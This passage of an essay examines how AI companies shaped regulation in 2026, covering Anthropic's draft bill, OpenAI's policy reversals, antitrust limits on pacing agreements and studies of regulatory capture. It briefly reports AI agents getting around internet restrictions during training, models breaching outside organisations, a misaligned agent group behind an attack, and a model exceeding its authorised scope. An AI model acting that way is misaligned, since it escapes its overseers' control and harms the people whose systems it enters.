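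Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, show why one might distrust a company that asks lawmakers to wait for evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used the same request to delay regulation for years. The researchers also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose. Casper and his colleagues recommend passing laws that produce evidence, and Anthropic's support for transparency laws fits that advice.

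The move to mandatory testing is also the kind of change that self-interest would least predict, because the rule could stop Anthropic from selling a product. But the company was also much richer in 2026 and could more easily afford a testing regime that applied to all its main competitors. The essay alone can't show whether the new evidence or the change in the company's position mattered more.

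### The bill Anthropic wrote

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 gives a better idea of how much government power the company would accept. According to CNA, the government could block a model only if a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. A catastrophe would mean over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion, a threshold much like SB 53's. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

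Developers could pay the independent evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could halt the model's development, release or internal use.

The rival FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order directly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said Anthropic's draft was "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

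Hashim (2026) criticized the draft more harshly in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. He argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was, and that it could prevent stronger regulation. To him, the draft seemed to put business interests ahead of safety.

One difference between the essay and the draft supports Hashim's suspicion. Amodei's essay listed automated research among the risks that could justify blocking a model, but it isn't among the three grounds in the draft as Politico reported it. If thezvi is right that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI systems that help to build their successors, this ground could hurt the company most. The omission could also be innocent, since automated research harms nobody directly and the draft would still cover a weapon or an escaped model that came out of it. By then, though,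 it might be too late to slow the research.

The word "imminent" could also matter a lot. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage in the next three years. The expected loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but a judge might well decide that a 2% chance over three years isn't imminent.

Anthropic had its own reason to want a judge involved. The Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A bill that left the decision to one department and a court would protect the company from a repeat. The bill would equally protect any company whose politics a future president disliked, and Amodei had asked in his essay for safeguards against political favouritism.

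Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Such rules make up much of the state laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* said that overriding them contradicted Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." The draft contradicts that statement only if it isn't a strong federal law, and Bullock, Hashim and Anthropic disagree about whether it is.

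Not everything in the draft favours Anthropic over smaller firms. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the underlying policy framework leaves smaller companies out. Its rules cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A start-up below these thresholds would pay nothing, so the draft is a poor example of a company raising its rivals' costs.

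The leak put Anthropic on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). Within four days of Politico's story, the company promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's reputation depends partly on safety advocates, so their anger hurts the company, but they could apply this pressure only because somebody leaked the text.

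### OpenAI's path from SB 1047 to mandatory rules

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation more than once. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill. Kwon argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should make such rules instead.

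According to Axios (2025), the leading companies had stopped calling for regulation by March 2025 and were talking about growth and beating China. That month, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws.

In its June 2026 agenda, OpenAI supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also said Congress should require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones. On 9 September Lehane went further, writing that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and urging Congress to act before it adjourned.

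NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* linked the September statement to public alarm over the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI had already asked for mandatory evaluations in June, before the July attack, so the attack can't explain the whole reversal. The September statement added urgency and more support for the states.

Lehane endorsed four California bills. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. The other two concern chatbots for children and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills, and NDTV reported that the company had lobbied against some of them.

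All four bills had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI's support came too late to affect the legislature's votes, so it is little evidence of what the company would have given up to get the bills passed. The endorsement still has some value because it will make it more awkward for OpenAI to ask Congress to override the new laws.

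Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities, which is plausible and resembles Amodei's explanation. But the threat of strict legislation was growing at the same time. Days after Lehane's statement, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block models. The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence came the same month. A company that expected a strict law would have good reason to support a moderate one.

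The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress and made a strict law more likely, so it is still unknown whether OpenAI's support would last without that threat.

### Whether business models predict positions

An open-weight developer publishes the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. The developer can't then withdraw the model or monitor its use, so rules that require either are hard to meet. A company that sells access to a closed model can do both. Open-weight developers would therefore probably resist safety rules more.

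Meta fits this prediction. When it was the best-known American open-weight developer, it opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which mostly sell closed models, all signed it.

Business models don't explain every company's position. Google opposed SB 1047 too, although it had little to fear as an open-weight developer. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would probably have covered xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic sold nearly the same products in nearly the same way in 2024, yet OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic cautiously favoured it. Their leaders' beliefs, or the customers and recruits they hoped to attract, explain that difference better than their business models do.

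OpenAI's current position on open models also does not suggest that it wants to hobble them, although critics close to the White House say that the big developers are lobbying for rules that protect their dominance. Lehane wrote that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name" and should not apply to start-ups. This may not have been much of a concession. By his own account, most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier, so OpenAI may not see them as the main threat to its business.

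Companies' positions on state laws follow their business interests more closely. Google and Meta use AI in advertising, search and social media, so a broad state law can affect them in many more ways than a rule about frontier models. Both belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which campaigns for a single national standard.

The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. About 94% of the saving therefore depends on CCIA's guess about how much state laws slow adoption. Its complaint about the number of state AI bills is better supported, since states introduced 1,134 in 2025 and enacted 131.

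Congress has so far been unreceptive to blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 a draft from Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year ban instead, and a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

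Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on 19 November, would make the federal standard a minimum that states could exceed. In its June agenda, OpenAI supported overriding state laws on the same frontier risks, and Anthropic's draft would also override some of them. The two companies' reactions to the rewrite will show how much their support for federal law depends on overriding state laws.

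### A voluntary accord and campaign money

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company, according to the Associated Press. No law enforces it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Six companies that had disagreed about almost every serious bill all signed the accord, so signing it doesn't distinguish one from another. An accord acceptable to companies with such different interests probably requires little of them. An outside auditor could still be useful if the companies published who it was and what it was allowed to see.

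Election spending is better evidence of what people in the industry want than official positions are, because it costs them money, and the two don't always match. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, which OpenAI's agenda later supported. Brockman donated personally, so this doesn't prove that the company was insincere, but a legislator might reasonably give more weight to the president's donations than to the policy team's web page.

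Meta set up its own political committees in 2025 to support candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, and Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's testing and employment proposals. The companies are partly spending against each other, which suggests they don't all want the same law.

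Spending alone doesn't prove that money changed a law. Donors often support candidates who already agree with them or who look likely to win, and bills can fail for other reasons. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill on safety plans and whistleblower rights. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Because the industry might dislike such a bill, someone who didn't know about the White House's opposition could easily have credited the industry with its defeat.

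### What studies of influence can establish

Regulatory capture means that policy serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that it is the normal result of regulation, because a few firms with a lot at stake will work harder to influence a rule than millions of voters who each have little at stake. Capture is hard to prove in a particular case, because you have to show both that the industry changed the policy and that the public was worse off for it.

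Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials discuss. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named influence over academics, and nine named information management. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned the companies' high status.

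Interviews are a good way to discover channels of influence that leave no written record, but they can't show how often a channel works. Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, which doesn't measure how many policies it changed, and people who study AI policy may share the same assumptions about it. If companies do influence policy mainly by setting the agenda, votes on bills won't show most of that influence, because the reforms companies dislike most will never reach a vote.

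In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked at news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 articles published between 2023 and 2025 around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common mechanisms were arguing that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, and evading or contentiously interpreting laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition.

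The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* shows that journalists often describe attempts at regulatory capture. It doesn't show how common those attempts are, since lobbying and reporting on it both peak around big negotiations. It also counts an argument as an instance of capture whether or not the argument is true. Some regulation does stifle innovation, and an honest company would say so in the same words as a dishonest one. The researchers say they can't draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power.

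Another method is to score the policy documents. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures how strongly a text emphasises each of five goals: safety, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The tool would suit companies' comments on the US AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 strategy. The scores could show that one company wrote more about national security and less about competition than another, but not whether it did so from conviction or because it thought the administration would listen. The tool is also designed not to measure whether a policy would work.

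*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what companies tell regulators. American agencies often have to invite public comments before making a rule. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

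Tran and colleagues found that in public comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. One theory of capture predicts the opposite, that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material nobody else can match. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture.

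Comments are only part of how companies make their case, which they also do in private meetings, congressional testimony and the press. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so firms may be leaving detailed arguments to the associations that represent them. The researchers also removed reports attached to the comments, which might have contained companies' technical evidence. Their "business" group included all kinds of firms, not just frontier developers.

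Businesses did not stand out for citing themselves either. Of the 38 commenters who made 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. But 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this as a lead for further study. AI researchers of all kinds publish before peer review, but an official who receives an unreviewed paper from the company that produced it has little to check it against.

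Counting how often agencies cite public comments can't show whether they acted on them. Tran and colleagues describe an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. To show that a company's request led to a particular clause, a study would need to trace the clause from the request into a draft and find out whether officials had already planned to include it. Comparing similar bills that met different amounts of lobbying would also help, as long as companies hadn't lobbied hardest where they expected to win.

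### The companies' expertise

Defenders of the companies reply that lawmakers should listen to the people who understand the technology. Wei and colleagues agree that industry participation is important in policymaking. A company that has run dangerous-capability tests knows how long they take and which ones give meaningless results. Amodei's warning about useless compliance work came from experience that no university or agency had. Officials who ignored such knowledge could easily write a law that gave auditors plenty of work but failed to address the danger.

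*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues against new regulation on the grounds that officials who know they lack expertise will seek it from the dominant companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. New rules meant to protect the public may therefore end up protecting those companies. This is a risk in AI, where the technology changes quickly and a few companies have most of the information. But without a law, officials still depend on the companies and can't compel them to disclose anything. Wei and colleagues suggest building technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding from outside the industry.

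Expertise also matters more for some parts of a law than for others. Anthropic's staff are well placed to tell Congress whether an evaluator can test a model for biological risks in a month, and other developers can confirm or dispute their answer. But Anthropic's staff have no special authority on whether the government should have to wait for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths before it can ask a judge to act. That depends on how much danger the public is willing to accept, and the people exposed to the danger have at least as much right to decide it as those who would bear the cost of the delay.

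## The 2026 call to slow down, and what costly actions show about motives

On 12 September 2026, two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to build AI more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since roughly that summer, and he thought this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Second, although the Hugging Face attack had done little damage, he warned against dismissing it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

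Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

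His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators. A company can do this alone, as Anthropic promised to.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. This needs rivals to take part, and some versions need help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. No company can do this.

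The third step met immediate resistance. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The White House later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but it falls far short of an agreed limit on the pace of AI development.

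The second step has a longer history. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate pauses when a model fails. The main obstacle is the prisoner's dilemma named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose that two equal companies each earn 10 if both race and 9 if both slow down, and that each values the extra safety of a joint slowdown at 3. Both would rather slow down together (9 + 3 = 12) than race (10). But if only one slows down, it loses customers and ends up with 5, while the other gets 15. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so even two companies that sincerely want a slowdown will keep racing unless something binds them both.

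### Antitrust law and the second step

A contract between the companies could bind them, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts judge agreements under Section 1 in one of two ways. They treat some kinds, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge the rest by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits and harms to competition.

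A promise among developers to improve their models more slowly could count as restricting output. Holland & Knight suggest that a court would take a very different view of companies that did safety research together but each set its own timetable. That arrangement, however, would not include an agreement to slow down.

A safety motive may not help either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court answered that anyone who thinks competition itself is dangerous should take that argument to Congress.

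Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation, even if the legal worry is unfounded. His examples of such cooperation include testing each other's models, sharing reports of accidents and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Until 2024, federal agencies had joint guidelines on when competitors may work together.

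Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request a ruse. Suspicion is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily go on to discuss prices. But the share sale can't explain where the request came from, because Felstead quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety cooperation the law already allowed. The request has grown since then, as a waiver goes much further than guidance.

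Antitrust law restricts agreements between companies, so Amodei couldn't simply settle a timetable with Sam Altman. It wouldn't stop companies from obeying a speed limit that Congress set for all of them. It also doesn't stop a company from delaying its own model, so it doesn't explain why Amodei's September plan left Anthropic free to keep its own timetable in the meantime.

### Whom the plan would help

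Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argued that every proposal in the essay benefits Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way. He said the government would require competitors to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, while the industry would shape its own rules. He preferred an idea from Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could enforce existing rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

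*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, made a similar complaint from the right, arguing that only rich, established companies could afford to comply. The plan also didn't name any model that Anthropic would delay. The only step Anthropic took alone was to let evaluators in, which a company can do while training at full speed.

Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 100 on some scale of capability, a rival's scores 90, and both gain 10 points a month. Anthropic is one month ahead. A rule that halved everyone's speed would stretch its lead to two months. Suppose instead that a rule stopped everyone at 110 until they could show that a more capable model would be safe. Anthropic would reach the limit after one month and have to wait, and the rival would catch up a month later.

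The September essay discussed limits on the rate of progress, which sounds like the first kind of rule. The November essay was closer to the second. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei now preferred to block models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, and wanted a qualified agency to set the thresholds. He proposed no values for them. The rule would cost Anthropic a great deal if the threshold were just above its current models, but nothing for years if it were far above them.

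The November essay also tests Karpf's prediction that Anthropic would revise its proposals when they became inconvenient. Anthropic's draft bill of October would have overridden many state laws and required the government to go to a judge before blocking a model, and it did not include automated research among the grounds for blocking one. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits (quoted in thezvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. That rule would slow the automated research that thezvi considers the core of Anthropic's business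 plan.

These revisions made the proposals more burdensome for Anthropic, the opposite of what Karpf predicted. But they followed a leak and an angry reaction from safety advocates, and an outline in an essay commits the company to less than the text of a bill does. The revised bill Anthropic has promised will be better evidence of its motives. Like the October draft, the outline would exempt small start-ups, but one that grew large enough to compete with Anthropic would have to follow the rules.

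Amodei still rejects the remedy that would hurt Anthropic most. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, China too. If he would, the obstacle is fear of China. If he wouldn't, his case rests on the other two reasons, which also favour continuing Anthropic's business.

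### Alexander's defence of the warnings

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers critics who are more cynical than Karpf. They say that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get competitors banned. Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

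For the first, he cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% thought safety research should have higher priority.

The survey is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the worry. It doesn't show that outsiders are just as worried as insiders, because Alexander gives figures only for the whole sample. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer, and knowing how to build AI models doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction. The survey came before the accidents and resignations of 2026, which Alexander guesses would have pushed the numbers up. It also measured worry, not support for Amodei's plan. A researcher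 who puts the risk at 10% might want embedded evaluators, a ban or government ownership.

Alexander's individual examples are mixed. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is a former insider who began his public campaign after leaving Google. Yoshua Bengio, a co-winner, is a better example of an independent expert. Yann LeCun, the third winner, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If talk of extinction were simply good marketing, one would expect him to warn of it too.

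The history is stronger evidence. Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the risk of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to make companies cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to executives that AI developers form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

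This is more than Alexander's argument needs, because it shows that Amodei had both the fear and an early version of the remedy years before Anthropic could have profited from either. His employer was already a leading developer in 2017, so even then the plan gave companies like his a central role. The details that would determine who gains, such as the thresholds and the terms of the waiver, came much later.

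Later events give some support to the third reply, that such a plot would be poor strategy. After the November essay, Representative Greg Casar renewed his call to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A company that only wanted to sell software would be foolish to give lawmakers arguments for banning its next product. However, the warnings did not frighten investors away from Anthropic's share sale. Companies also adopt bad strategies quite often, so a plan's stupidity doesn't prove that nobody tried it.

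Alexander makes a good case that there was no plot, but Karpf never alleged one. A person can truly fear a danger and still be drawn to the remedies that require the least sacrifice from them, like the paid advisers in the valuation experiment. A convenient remedy can still be a good one, since Amodei's plan could suit Anthropic and also give researchers time they badly need.

### Promises that became expensive

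A company's actions when safety costs it money are better evidence of its motives than an essay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rulebook for dangerous models, used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

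The same people ran Anthropic before and after this change, and by Amodei's account the evidence of danger was growing in the first half of 2026. Competition can therefore explain the weaker promise, but a belief that AI had become safer can't. Anthropic can reasonably reply that the world may be no safer if Anthropic pauses while a less careful rival takes the lead. But the new policy keeps the promise for when the company has a large lead and could pause without losing much, and drops it for a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

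*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether companies keep voluntary commitments. It covers all 16 companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The eight commitments were on subjects such as testing models for dangers, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't.

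The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and Meta, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Security for model weights was by far the weakest area. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company could score zero in this study without breaking its promise. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and that a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some of the signatories mostly don't build models, so they had few weights to guard. Protecting weights is the kind of work that a company concerned about its reputation would neglect, because it is expensive and outsiders can't see it. But a company that protected its weights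 and kept the details secret would also score zero. The study also can't show whether the promise changed what a high-scoring company did.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what a company must do and let the public check whether it has done so. OpenAI's charter shows why the wording matters. As Felstead quotes it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI might have to give up its whole business to keep that promise. But the quoted passage doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious or close enough, so OpenAI could always conclude that no rival qualified.

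### Pauses and what they cost

Several companies did hold back in 2026, whether or not they had promised to. A pause is weaker evidence of a company's motives if the company had another reason to stop. Suppose a company interested only in profit would pause after a serious accident 80% of the time, and one that also cared about safety would do so 95% of the time. An observer who initially thought the two kinds equally likely would, after seeing a pause, put the chance that the company cared about safety at only 54%. Now suppose the profit-only company would delay a model without any accident 10% of the time, and the safety-minded one 40%. Seeing such a delay would raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 80%. These percentages are invented, but they show why an unforced delay is more informative than a pause after an accident.

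| Restraint in 2026 | What prompted it | Other reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks | US export controls | The law left it no choice |
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack | Security; risk of lawsuits |
| Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations | Security; risk of lawsuits |
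| OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around internet restrictions during training | Security; reputation |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Customers' trust; risk of lawsuits |
| Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Reputation |
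| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for capability research | No incident that Amodei named | Reputation |

The export-control suspension is not evidence about Anthropic's motives. Fortune (2026) described it as part of a period of government restrictions with few clear rules.

OpenAI's first pause is only slightly better evidence. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety in August. OpenAI had lost control of its own agents, and carrying on unchanged would have risked a second break-in. Anthropic's pause that month is similar evidence. The company described pausing its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*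 (2026). Its own models had already broken into other organisations' systems, so ordinary security practice would have called for a pause like this.

The later OpenAI pause may have cost more. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that their September pause had come at a real competitive cost, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. But OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity for existing ones, while Altman was telling staff that it might join its rivals in a voluntary pause. Pausing a training run can free computers to serve paying customers, which would reduce the cost of stopping. The shortage doesn't prove that OpenAI paused to free up computers.

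OpenAI gave up a product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, in a year when it was struggling to meet its revenue targets. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts needs the agent to do only what it is told, so a company with no special concern for safety might have held this model back too. But OpenAI still raised money in November, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument about profit, that investors would abandon a developer that shelved an expensive model.

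Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi thinks the company sometimes accepts a near-term loss, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January. This delay is the best recent evidence for Amodei's claim, because it affected a particular model and neither a law nor an accident required it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller experiments continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

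Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at about $69 billion a year. If the next model raised sales by a fifth (an invented figure), delaying it by six weeks would cost roughly $1.6 billion in revenue, only about 2% of what the company had just raised by selling shares. A longer delay could cost much more if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

The timing helps Karpf's case a little. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after the share sale, when a fall in the price could no longer reduce the amount it raised. But the founders and most of the staff still held their shares, so bad news could cost them a lot. A bigger problem is that outsiders never saw the original schedule. Large training runs can slip for technical reasons, and a company could present such a delay as caution. Embedded evaluators with access to the company's plans could check for this. Amodei said that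 Anthropic would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. An extension would be more convincing than the first six weeks, because it would cost more and the company would be keeping its word.

The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time, and Amodei presented it as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the offer was so small it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's position to a proposal to slow to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the proposed speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

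Häggström supposed that it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would total 12 to 18 months. Amodei could answer that a company that waited 90 days while its rivals didn't would soon have no lead left to use for good, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. If so, the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is a fair measure of how much safety Anthropic is giving up to competition, based on its own chief executive's estimate of what the danger calls for.

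## Why outsiders can see problems that insiders miss

Häggström needed no confidential information to object that a 14-day wait was too short. Outsiders usually know less than insiders about how AI models work, but they sometimes notice a danger or a remedy that insiders have overlooked. They may have different interests, distance from habits that insiders no longer notice, and different knowledge. An outsider can have some of these advantages without the others. An engineer at a rival company has different interests but much the same training, while a safety researcher at a nonprofit may own no Anthropic shares and still think just as Anthropic's employees do.

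### Different interests

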